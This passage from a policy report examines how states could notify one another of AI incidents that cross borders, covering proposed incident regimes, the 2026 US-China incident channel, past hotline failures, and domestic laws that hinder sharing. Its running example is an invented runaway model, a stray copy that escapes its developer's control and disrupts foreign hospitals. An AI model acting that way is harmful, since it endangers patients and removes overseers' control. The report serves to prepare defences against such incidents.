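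The warning also depends on how quickly State A's government learns of the danger. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) describes a domestic rule that could help. Before deploying an advanced system, its developer would write a "national security case", a set of claims about the system's safety. Within 24 hours of discovering any event that weakened one of those claims, the developer would have to report it to a government agency.

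A stray copy would surely weaken such a claim. If the developer used all 24 hours, State A's government would hear at hour 28, only two hours earlier than in the original timetable and 18 hours after the hospitals lost their records. An international rule would therefore have to set a domestic deadline of a few hours for the most dangerous events or let companies warn foreign governments directly.

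### Who would tell whom?

In civil aviation, Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention assigns the duty to notify by role. The country where an aircraft crashes must promptly notify the countries where it was registered, designed and manufactured, as well as its operator's country. A similar rule for AI would require State C to notify both State A and State B. But State C doesn't know that a model is involved, whereas crash investigators can usually tell who built the aircraft.

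The broadest proposal for AI comes from The Future Society, a policy organisation. Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026), which announces The Future Society's report of the same name, describes a six-pillar plan for shared infrastructure. The Future Society says governments, international bodies and leading AI companies would use it to detect, prepare for and respond to incidents together. In October 2026 the organisation added that governments need to be able to detect and handle incidents at home, and also need dedicated channels for warning other countries.

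The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, an account of a meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, recommends immediate reporting of severe incidents and voluntary reporting of near misses. Countries would keep different laws but make their reporting systems compatible. Most participants favoured common practices, partly because companies might otherwise move to countries with weaker rules. Others doubted that countries with different attitudes to risk and different capacities could agree on them.

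Another proposal is for national AI institutes to exchange data within 24 to 48 hours. Their staff could understand a technical report, and several institutes already work together in an international network. But most institutes depend on companies' cooperation, so they could share only what a company had chosen to tell them. The *Mapping* study found that the EU's AI Office was the only evaluation body in its sample with the power to act on its findings. The deadline is also long for an emergency. If the 48 hours began when State A's government learned the cause at hour 30, State C might not receive the data until hour 78, 30 hours after its hospitals began turning emergency patients away.

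Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that governments will agree on more after a crisis than before one, and should prepare for that moment. They would draft treaties now but leave enforcement, costs and limits on sovereignty until they decide whether to bring the treaties into force. Postponing these issues makes drafting easier, and the quick adoption of the nuclear treaties after Chernobyl supports the approach. But postponed issues can also delay a treaty, as disagreement over a postponed annex has kept the Pandemic Agreement from entering into force.

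Chatham House also notes that international organisations could write procedures without waiting for a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. The UN's office for digital and emerging technologies could write a protocol for AI incidents that cross borders. Such a protocol would not bind governments, but it would at least specify who receives notifications.

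The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) covers only the contents of a report and does not oblige anyone to send one. It lists 29 items, including the harm, its severity, the people affected and the AI model involved. Countries that used it could compare incidents and notice patterns, which criterion 4 requires. But 29 items are too many for the first hour of an emergency, so a short first notice followed by the full form would work better.

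| Proposal | Who would tell whom | Trigger or speed | What a state would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gomez and colleagues' criteria | They leave this to others | Three events at once; other incidents after assessment | Some freedom to decide what counts as serious |
| The Future Society's shared infrastructure | Governments, international bodies and companies tell each other | Severe incidents immediately | Some control over channels and formats, but not over its own AI rules |
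| Network of AI institutes | Institutes tell each other | 24 to 48 hours | Approval of each message its institute sends |
| Stauffacher's binding core | States under binding rules | Loss of control or extreme misuse | The freedom to handle those dangers entirely alone |
| Chatham House's treaties drafted in advance | States that join | Set in the treaty | Nothing until it consents to the treaty |
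| OECD format | Anyone who chooses to use it | None | Almost nothing |

States that consented to these proposals would mostly give up discretion over when to report an incident and what to say about it. None of the proposals would give foreign officials a right to enter a laboratory merely because they had received a notice. The concession is much smaller than the word "sovereignty" suggests, although a government that uses silence as a bargaining tool may not consider it small.

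Secrecy is a more practical obstacle. The Future Society recommends trusted intermediaries that would collect reports from companies and governments, then remove the names or combine the reports before passing them on. Banks and power companies already share information about cyber threats through similar organisations. Anonymous reports help people learn about common weaknesses, but they are less useful when State C has to ask a particular developer how to stop its model. An intermediary would need permission to reveal the company's name to an affected state in an emergency.

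### How narrow should the rule be?

Stauffacher, who founded the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace, would limit binding rules to loss of control and extreme misuse. One argument for so short a list is that states are more likely to consent to it, because they have similar interests in hearing about a runaway model but disagree about political speech, privacy and how to regulate companies. The nuclear notification treaty is a good precedent, because it won wide support without requiring states to report weapons accidents. The Future Society reports that thirty countries and the EU have endorsed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, so there is some support for acting on this subject, though endorsing a call commits a government to much less than accepting a duty does.

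A short list would leave out many real incidents. Grok's images would probably not qualify, even though Just Security calls them an easy case because no country protects sexual images of children. The Medicare breach might not qualify either. These omissions are acceptable for an emergency channel, since regulators can deal with slower harms in other ways and officials will pay more attention to a channel that carries few messages.

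Leaving out military and unreleased systems would be much worse, and governments could easily exclude both. The EU AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and South Korea's AI law exempts those developed and used solely for defence or national security under a presidential decree. Even the World Internet Conference study leaves out military AI. Yet a military system may be more dangerous than a commercial one, and fewer outsiders would know it existed. As for unreleased systems, the models behind the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches were both internal. The Future Society notes that dangerous behaviour often first appears when companies use new models internally.

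Unreleased systems are the easier of the two to include. The rule could apply based on what a system has done and whether its developer can still control it, regardless of whether it has been released or sold. Companies would want to keep a new model's abilities secret, but a first warning doesn't need to reveal much about them.

Governments will almost certainly demand an exemption for military systems, as they did for nuclear weapons. A treaty could limit the exemption to systems under military command when the incident began, so that State A could not call a commercial model military after it had escaped. A government could also warn others that certain traffic was dangerous without saying where it came from. The older duty to warn would still apply, because the mines in the Corfu Channel were weapons and the court found that Albania should have warned ships about them. The treaty could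 state that its military exemption does not affect this duty.

### Reporting without blame

A company that expects punishment for an honest report has a reason to delay it. The experts at The Future Society's meeting warned that harsh penalties discourage disclosure, that purely compulsory systems may produce poor reports that companies file only to comply, and that voluntary systems miss serious harm. They also worried that competition law might stop rival developers from discussing a shared danger, and recommended a legal safe harbour for these discussions.

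Aviation shows how to protect people who report incidents. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American pilots, controllers and other aviation staff. The aviation regulator generally waives its penalty for someone who unintentionally broke a rule and reported it within ten days, unless the case involves a crime or an accident. The *Mapping* study records a similar approach to AI in India, where guidelines propose a national incident database to which people could report without threat of a penalty, and a committee on financial AI recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach" to disclosure.

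In the simple model of nuclear accidents, reporting an incident is better than hiding it when the chance of discovery exceeds D / (D + E), where D is the loss from admitting the incident (not the number in criterion 7) and E is the extra loss from being caught hiding it. If D is 10 and E is 20, the threshold is one in three. If such protection from penalties halves D, the threshold falls to one in five. But if it also covers those who hid an incident and halves E, the threshold returns to one in three. An amnesty for late reporters would therefore undo much of the benefit.

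Legal protection cannot prevent the other harms that may follow an honest report, such as lost customers, foreign bans and exposed secrets. For a company about to list on a stock market, or an army with a secret system, these could be far worse than any fine.

The injured also have a claim. If patients in State C died, their families would not accept that an early warning had released the developer from responsibility. It would be fairer to protect the report but not the conduct behind it. Courts and regulators could not treat the notice as an admission of fault, but they could still rely on logs, witnesses and other evidence. Governments could apply the same principle to each other, as the UN's cyber experts did when they said that acknowledging a request is not an admission. The protection should also cover only reports made soon after the company or government discovers the incident. Ten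 days is a suitable limit for reporting a pilot's honest mistake, but a runaway model would have to be reported within a few hours.

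## Will the United States and China tell each other about an AI incident?

In September 2026 the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI developers, agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Each government's public text has only one sentence about the channel. In several earlier crises, China did not answer American calls.

### The September agreement

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. Within a week, both governments announced an agreement at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (Korea Times, 2026) quotes the American text, and *China and the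 United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the Chinese text.

| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

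The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list keeps "AI". The difference does not matter if both terms mean the same technology. But if American officials take "super intelligence" to mean something narrower, they might decide that a runaway model was too ordinary to count and not report it, while Chinese officials expected to be told.

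Neither text sets a response time. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it is also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. The American proposal concerned incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), but the agreed wording contains no such limit. The same article quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", though a direct line between two governments would be very unlikely to lead to that.

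The two armed forces separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Nobody has said publicly whether an incident involving a military AI system would be reported through that arrangement or the new channel.

### What did November add?

On 10 November Bessent said the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The two countries would share methods for testing models and create a direct line for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later public statements still did not specify who would staff the line, what counted as an incident or what should happen after an alert.

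Trump and Xi met on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. They discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account, reports that Xi called for more communication about AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, and that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. It doesn't mention the incident channel or a separate session of the AI dialogue, although the summit itself may have been the exchange promised for November.

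The channel may therefore have been agreed on but never put into operation. The two governments could have privately exchanged telephone numbers, which they would have no reason to publish. But even with those numbers, a duty officer in Beijing would need instructions for handling a message about stolen model weights.

### Earlier crises

Washington and Beijing set up a hotline between their leaders in 1998. The Defense Telephone Link, a line between their defence ministries, followed in 2008 and requires 48 hours' notice for a call. Elmgren and Koh, two researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, write in the post *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that neither line has worked well in a crisis. The table includes their four examples and one case in which the United States stayed silent.

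| Crisis | Who wanted to talk | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| American aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | The United States, to explain and apologise | Calls on the hotline went unanswered; President Jiang Zemin took one from President Clinton about a week later |
| An American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collide near Hainan, 2001 | The United States, to recover its crew | Calls on the hotline went unanswered; the American ambassador negotiated the crew's return after 11 days |
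| The American submarine *Connecticut* hits an underwater mountain in the South China Sea, 2021 | China, which asked for details | The US Navy announced the accident after five days and at first gave only a vague location |
| Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives, visits Taiwan, 2022 | The United States, to keep military contacts open | China cancelled several military talks, and the defence line lay unused |
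| The United States shoots down a Chinese balloon, 2023 | The United States | China's defence minister refused a call, and the defence line lay unused |

Suppose State A in the invented case were the United States and State C were China. If American officials learned the cause at hour 30 and then asked for a call on the defence line, they would be connected at hour 78. An embassy could deliver a letter much sooner.

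The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 has a better record. Under the agreement, naval and air force officers from both countries usually meet once a year to discuss safety at sea and in the air. It did not prevent the Hainan collision, but the two sides held a special meeting under it that September to discuss how to avoid another. Officers who meet regularly also learn whom to ask for on the other side, which they can't learn from having a hotline.

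Even these meetings have stopped for political reasons. Chinese officers did not attend a session planned for December 2020, and a Chinese navy spokesman said the United States had insisted on its own topics. China also cancelled the maritime meetings after Pelosi's visit, and they resumed in April 2024. The agreement has survived for more than 25 years, which is good evidence that the two countries can keep up a narrow technical exchange, but much weaker evidence that they would do so when they needed it.

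### What explains the silences?

Non-interference explains little of this history, because calling a government does not coerce it and China had agreed to both phone lines. China also accepted calls at other tense moments. In October 2020 and January 2021, Mark Milley, the most senior American general, assured his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, by phone that the United States was not about to attack.

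Sovereignty was part of China's grievance in both cases. American bombs had hit its embassy in 1999, and the damaged surveillance aircraft of 2001 landed on Hainan without permission. But a state that protests what it sees as a violation of its sovereignty is not necessarily claiming that sovereignty excuses it from talking.

Displeasure with the United States best explains why China cancelled talks in 2022 and declined a call in 2023. China said it cancelled the talks in response to Pelosi's visit. In 2023 its defence ministry said that the United States, by shooting down the balloon, had failed to create a proper atmosphere for a call. Military contacts resumed after Xi met President Biden in November 2023. By then relations had improved, but China's doctrine on non-interference had not changed.

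Slow internal approval probably contributed to the silence in 1999 and 2001. An official who picks up the phone before the leadership has agreed on a position may say the wrong thing and suffer for it. Slow approval could explain hours of silence, perhaps a few days, but not the months without military talks after Pelosi's visit. Military secrecy is the most likely reason for the American delay over the submarine.

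The four Chinese cases, where the basic event was public almost at once, show little sign of fear that a report would become an accusation. That fear could matter much more for an AI incident that only one side had noticed. If China reported that thieves had copied a powerful model, American officials might use the report to argue for tighter controls on chips. If the United States reported a runaway model, China might quote the message at the UN as proof that American companies were reckless.

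An incident that looks like an attack would also cause the kind of anger that has closed these lines before. If an American model disrupted Chinese hospitals, leaders in Beijing might refuse to take the call explaining that it was an accident. But in 1999 China needed only an apology from Clinton, which could wait. A government whose hospitals are failing would have a strong reason to answer, because it would need to know how to stop the model.

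All the known incidents of 2026 involved models from American companies, so the first test of the channel may well be whether the United States sends China a warning.

### Who sets the agenda?

According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said before the September summit that the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They expected the administration to tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway. Their suspicion resembles the navy's 2020 complaint that Washington chooses the topics.

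The complaint has some merit. The United States proposed the alert system, the New York talks left out its export controls on chips, and it tightened those controls again just before the Shenzhen meeting. But leaving chips out can also be defended. Both countries benefit from a warning about a runaway model, whatever happens to chip sales. If they linked the two, either could hold up the channel to win a concession on trade. Elmgren and Koh write that China has sought such concessions before in return for joining bilateral mechanisms.

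Other Chinese experts are more favourable. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that the two countries should cooperate in practical ways while they compete. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), she calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without an official dialogue, despite a growing number of incidents. The Chinese government also has its own reasons to worry. Elmgren and Koh note that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and that Xi has spoken of technology escaping control.

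Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, described China's terms for cooperation after the Washington visit. Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports him as saying that "respect" includes respect for each other's sovereignty and political system, and that "reciprocity" means neither side stands above the other. An incident channel can meet these terms if both governments send warnings through it. It would fit them less well if Washington used it mainly to ask about Chinese companies.

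### A standing dialogue

The United States sent technical experts to the last official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes Washington as treating the talks as a way to manage risks, and Beijing as treating them partly as a way to stabilise relations, much like earlier talks on climate. That gives Beijing a reason to suspend AI talks when relations are bad, as it did with the climate talks after Pelosi's visit.

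In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren of IAPS propose a permanent body modelled on the maritime agreement. It would have four functions:

1. develop shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents;
2. exchange information routinely about risks, incidents and each country's own rules;
3. establish procedures for notifying each other of an incident;
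4. consult after an incident and review what happened.

Appointed representatives would lead a coordinating group, with subgroups that bring together technical officials, people from industry, and military and civilian cybersecurity specialists. Existing defence channels would deal with military AI in the physical world, presumably including drones. The two governments would introduce all this in phases. Shared definitions are a natural place to begin, since notification depends on them, but the governments should not have to agree on them before setting up a working emergency contact.

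Bringing in industry is the most useful part of the design, because developers will usually hold the evidence. The routine exchanges matter as well. The American and Soviet Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened in 1988, have carried ordinary notices such as warnings of missile tests, so their staff did not have to learn the system during an emergency. The Asia Society, an American institution that studies relations with Asia, argues in *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* that approval from the leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies on both sides can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise the next step.

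In their post, Elmgren and Koh describe a smaller arrangement that could operate within such a dialogue, a voluntary channel that would carry only technical facts. Civilian agencies would run it, since military contacts are often the first to close. On the American side, these could be the State Department and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests companies' models. Their Chinese counterparts could be the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. The channel would cover sudden events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response. That would include the attack on State C's hospitals but not the breach of Australia's Medicare portal.

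Elmgren and Koh would keep accusations out of the channel by handling clearly hostile incidents by another state elsewhere. This is sensible once the facts are known, but in the first hours, when a message would be most useful, nobody may be able to tell a runaway model from an attack. A workable rule would be to use the channel for every unexplained incident and move a case elsewhere only when there is good evidence that a government was behind it.

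### What can a channel do without verification?

Neither government has agreed to let the other verify its statements. Either could still send information that the other can test, such as a description of a runaway model's network traffic. For example, Chinese engineers would not have to trust an American description, though they would be wise to try any suggested fix on an isolated machine first.

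A statement about intentions is much harder to use. In 2023 China said that its balloon was a civilian airship that the wind had blown off course. The United States called it a spying device. A government caught spying would have said the same thing as an innocent one, so the explanation persuaded few people in Washington. The same reasoning applies to a message saying that an AI incident was an accident:

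odds of an accident after the message = odds before × (chance of the message if it was an accident ÷ chance of the message if it was an attack)

If an attacker is as likely as an innocent government to send the message, the recipient learns nothing from it. But an attacker would rarely want to include instructions that actually stop the model. Suppose innocent governments would include such instructions 80% of the time and attackers 10%. A recipient who began with even odds and received them should then think an accident about 89% likely. These percentages are invented, and a cunning attacker might sacrifice one copy of the model to protect another, but the example shows why a sender should put technical help in the first message, ahead of any reassurance.

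Early notice of an incident does not guarantee foreign experts access to investigate it. In the first days of January 2020, the heads of the American and Chinese disease control centres spoke by telephone about the outbreak in Wuhan. The United States offered to send a team of experts, but China did not accept, and American specialists joined the investigation only in February, as part of the WHO's mission. An AI channel could fail in the same way if one government called promptly but then spent weeks declining the other's offers to send experts.

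A country receiving a message through a channel also cannot tell what the sender has left out. If the United States told China that a developer had deleted every stray copy of its model, Chinese engineers could confirm that the hostile traffic had stopped, but they could not tell whether another copy remained unused on a rented server in Virginia.

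## Which domestic laws keep incident information inside a country?

A government's own laws may forbid it from answering another government's questions about an AI incident, even if it wants to. In the invented case, State C would ask for a short warning, technical indicators (such as network addresses and the software flaws the model exploits), activity logs, results from tests of the model's capabilities, and perhaps its weights.

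A company can usually release its own information unless a law forbids it, but officials usually need legal authority or a superior's approval. Evidence can therefore become harder to share once a company has given it to its government.

### China

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids anyone in China to give data stored on the mainland to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. Under DigiChina's *Translation* of the law, a company whose violation has serious consequences faces a fine of up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and may lose its business licence. Its managers can also be fined. Chen (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, classifies the article as a blocking statute, a law that stops companies from complying with foreign authorities.

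Earlier drafts of the law covered only data that a foreign body had requested. According to Global Law Office (2021), a Chinese law firm, the final text dropped this condition, so a company also needs approval to volunteer data. Gibson Dunn (2021), an American firm, pointed out that the law does not identify the authority that gives approval. A developer in an emergency could lose hours finding out whom to ask.

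Whether the ban applies depends on who receives the data. A hospital or a computer emergency response team is not obviously a law enforcement body, so a Chinese developer could probably warn either one directly. A regulator such as the EU's AI Office probably counts as one, because the Chinese term covers administrative enforcement as well as policing. Separate rules restrict sending "important data" to anyone abroad.

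China has separate rules for software flaws. Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security Law* (2021) describes a requirement that makers of network products report flaws to the industry ministry within two days. The same rules bar people who find an undisclosed flaw from sharing it with foreigners other than the product's maker. If a runaway model were exploiting such a flaw in State C's hospital software, a Chinese developer could tell the software's maker but not the hospitals.

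China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, is the most severe of these laws. It covers secrets in science and technology as well as defence, and the usual sentence for illegally giving state secrets to foreigners is five to ten years in prison. Most commercial incidents would not involve state secrets, but an engineer who is unsure whether a government customer's system is secret has a strong reason not to disclose an incident involving it.

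China also requires companies to report incidents to its own authorities. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) explains that every network operator in the country, including foreign ones, must report an incident once it is "relatively large", for example if it exposes the personal information of more than a million people. The rules took effect on 1 November 2025. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come Into Effect* (2025) notes that they standardise existing duties without adding new ones. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report, and most other companies have four.

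If State A were China, its officials might hear of the stray copy by hour 8 rather than hour 30. This is uncertain because the reporting thresholds are mostly based on harm, and the developer knows of no victims at that point. The reports go only to Chinese authorities, so State C would learn nothing from them. However, Article 23 of the Data Security Law requires those authorities to publish warnings that concern the public after a data security incident, and foreigners can read these.

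On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not accessing them through a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of core technology from models trained on the most sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, core government work or key infrastructure. Exporting the other listed technologies would require a licence.

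Yuyuan Tantian's *What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?* (2026), an article from an account run by Chinese state television, gives some of the thresholds, such as more than 2 trillion parameters or a capability among the world's top ten. Open-source releases would get licences almost automatically. Until the list is final, companies must register before exporting, as DeepSeek and MiniMax have already done.

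A list of hostile network addresses is not model technology on any natural reading, so the controls should not stop a warning that contains one. They could easily stop a transfer of weights, but the exemption for programming interfaces would let State C's experts query a copy of the model that stayed in China.

### The United States

American officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a developer's own logs are not classified just because they are alarming. Nuclear weapons design is an exception. US law treats it as secret from the moment anyone writes it down, and testing whether a model can help build a nuclear bomb might produce such information. The 2009 executive order on classification lets the head of an agency disclose classified information to people not cleared to see it if this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life.

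Trade secrets are less of an obstacle than they look, because the company that owns a secret can release it whenever it likes. But once a developer has given its secrets to the government, a federal employee who passes them on without legal authority commits a crime. The developer could solve this by adding a sentence to its report that consents to the government sharing them.

Export control is the most unpredictable of the American laws. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic responded by disabling both models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

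The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a notice to a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told members of Congress that these letters follow a different process from licences. The department soon authorised release to specific trusted partners, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

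Lawyers dispute whether the order was valid. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that making a model available may not amount to an export, partly because the department has said that potential access to controlled technology is not a release of it. Even so, a company that receives such a letter will probably obey it before disputing it.

Suppose State A's government sent a similar letter at hour 30, hoping to limit the damage. The developer would have to take its foreign engineers off the affected model while they were trying to stop it. State C's experts could test the model only if the department approved them. The letter would not obviously forbid the developer from sending State C a description of the hostile traffic.

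Since 2022, US export controls on technology for hacking tools have exempted information exchanged to fix a cybersecurity incident. The exemption follows a 2017 decision by the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states coordinate their export lists. It covers only one group of controls, and China is not a member of the arrangement, but the text would be easy to adapt to AI incidents.

The United States also has a blocking law, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which generally forbids communication and storage companies to disclose the contents of their customers' messages. A company may give the contents to American authorities if someone is in danger of death or serious injury, but this exception does not cover foreign governments. Britain and Australia have agreements with the United States that let them order companies directly to hand over such data for serious crimes. Courts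 have not settled how far the act protects conversations with AI models.

Fear of lawsuits may also keep companies quiet. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share signs of cyber threats under its rules. It lapsed for six weeks in the autumn of 2025, and its current extension ends on 11 December 2026. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, power companies and other industries want Congress to renew it until 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the delay to Senator Rand Paul, who insists that a long renewal include a provision on speech.

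A lapse would not forbid anyone to share information, though cautious lawyers might advise waiting. The act is less useful across borders than its supporters imply, because its definition of who may receive protected information excludes foreign governments. It would not have covered OpenAI's email to Services Australia. A developer that wanted full protection would have to tell the US government and hope that officials there passed the warning on.

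### The European Union

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission, and therefore its AI Office, to keep companies' trade secrets and source code confidential. It may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have a confidentiality arrangement with it. If State C has no such arrangement, negotiating one during an incident would take too long.

A warning is easier to share. The same article preserves the Commission's existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including in cross-border cooperation. It arguably creates no new powers, but a warning that names no company and reveals no secret would be unlikely to breach confidentiality anyway.

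Data protection law applies because logs often contain personal information, and even a network address can count if whoever holds it could link it to a person. The General Data Protection Regulation lets companies send such data freely to countries whose protection the European Commission has found adequate, such as Japan. For other countries, companies can rely on an exception for important reasons of public interest recognised in EU or national law, without asking a regulator first. They can also avoid most of the problem by removing names from the logs.

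Article 48 of the regulation is a counterpart to China's Article 36. Under it, a foreign court's or authority's order to hand over personal data has no force in itself unless an international agreement supports it. A company may still send the data if another part of the regulation allows it, so Article 48 is considerably weaker than the Chinese ban, which requires official approval even if the company has a good reason to disclose.

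### What State C could obtain

The table applies laws of these kinds to the invented case. The delays are rough estimates for governments that have prepared nothing.

| What State C asks for | Law most likely to apply | Who can waive it or consent | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short warning | Usually none; state secrecy if State A has classified the incident | The office that classified it | Minutes, or days if classified |
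| Technical indicators | Limits on sending undisclosed flaws abroad; data protection for some addresses | State A's cyber regulator for flaws; the developer can apply a public-interest exception to addresses | Hours, or days if a flaw needs approval |
| The developer's logs | Trade secrets; privacy of communications; bans on giving data to foreign police | The developer for its secrets; State A's authorities for the rest, sometimes only under a treaty | Days to months |
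| The cloud company's server logs | The same kinds of law in State B | The cloud company and State B's authorities | Days to months |
| Results of the developer's own tests | Trade secrets; state secrecy if the tests involve weapons | The developer, and State A's government for weapons | Days |
| Results of State A's government tests | Classification; officials' duty to protect company secrets | The agency that ran the tests, with the developer's consent | Weeks |
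| The model's weights | Export control; trade secrets | State A's export authority and the developer, who must both agree | Months, and probably a refusal |

State C most urgently needs the first two items, which the law restricts least. The logs would mostly help it establish afterwards who was at fault. Domestic law therefore does little to excuse a failure to warn, but it seriously hinders an independent investigation.

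The table assumes that the developer keeps its weights private. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them. State C could then download the model and test it without asking anyone.

### How to share less, but sooner

Several offices may have to approve the same message. Suppose the developer asks for permission at hour 4, and the export, secrecy and data protection offices each take eight hours. The message leaves at hour 28 if they work one after another, or at hour 12 if they work at the same time. Both are too late, because the hospitals lose their records at hour 10. For the warning to reach State C in time, the offices need to have given their approval before the incident.

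The three offices could do this by approving a standard form in advance instead of clearing each message. The form would list the type of system, whether the developer still controls it, how to recognise its traffic, what has stopped it so far, and whom to call. A company could then send these facts to listed contacts abroad without further approval. The company should leave any undisclosed flaw off the form, because attackers could use it if the form leaked, and report it separately to the software's maker and the affected hospitals.

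Information outside the form would need an emergency waiver. The American clause on classified information is a good model because it specifies who decides and what must be at stake. Governments could write similar clauses into export and data laws and add a time limit, so that a request is approved unless someone refuses it within two hours. Security officials would object that a rival could stage a small incident to extract secrets. Governments could reduce this risk by limiting the waiver to indicators and to logs of what the model did to the requesting state.

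If logs cannot leave State A, State C could ask to have them checked there. Its cyber agency would give samples of the hostile traffic to a trusted intermediary in State A, such as a public AI institute, which would compare them with the developer's records and report only whether they matched. In China, even that report might need approval if it went to foreign police, because the Data Security Law defines data as any record of information. The report should therefore go to a response team. State C would also have to trust an institute that State A's government probably funds.

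Staged disclosure would combine these methods. The form would go out within an hour of the developer's first suspicion, and indicators would follow as engineers found them. Logs and test results would follow over the next few days, through the intermediary where necessary. The weights would stay on the developer's own machines, but State C's experts could test the model through a supervised connection. The Chinese draft appears to allow this, and the American order of June could allow it for approved partners.

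Each stage should start on a fixed schedule, even if the previous one is unfinished. Otherwise a reluctant government could send the form promptly and spend months finishing the second stage.

### Do these laws express sovereignty?

All of these laws rest on sovereignty, because a state needs authority over its territory to make any law, but only some of them exist to defend it. One way to tell is to ask whether the law would also stop the company from giving the same information to a recipient at home. Trade secret and privacy laws often would, because they protect companies and individuals wherever the recipient is. Article 36 would not, because it only bars a Chinese company from giving its logs to foreign police without approval. Article 35 requires the company to cooperate when China's own police obtain them lawfully.

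China recently applied a related law to the EU. On 19 August 2026 its justice ministry found that the cross-border methods the EU used to investigate the Chinese retailer JD.com were improper extraterritorial jurisdiction, according to the Shenzhen commerce promotion centre's *Weekly Report on Trade-Related Measures and Legal Services* (2026). That investigation concerned foreign subsidies, but the AI Office could easily meet the same objection if it demanded records from a developer in China. The developer would then risk a European fine for withholding the records and a Chinese fine for supplying them. This is the clearest case in which a sovereignty claim in domestic law could keep evidence of an AI incident inside a country.

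Export controls are harder to classify because they treat foreigners differently from citizens, as Article 36 does, but their main purpose is to keep valuable technology from rivals. The American order against Anthropic also applied to foreign nationals from allied countries, so it went well beyond that purpose.

A government's power to waive its own law matters because, in international law, a state cannot justify breaking a duty by pointing to its domestic law. If State A owes State C a warning, as it probably does from hour 30, it must change or waive any secrecy rule that prevents the warning. This principle is less helpful for logs and test results, because the duty to share those is uncertain.

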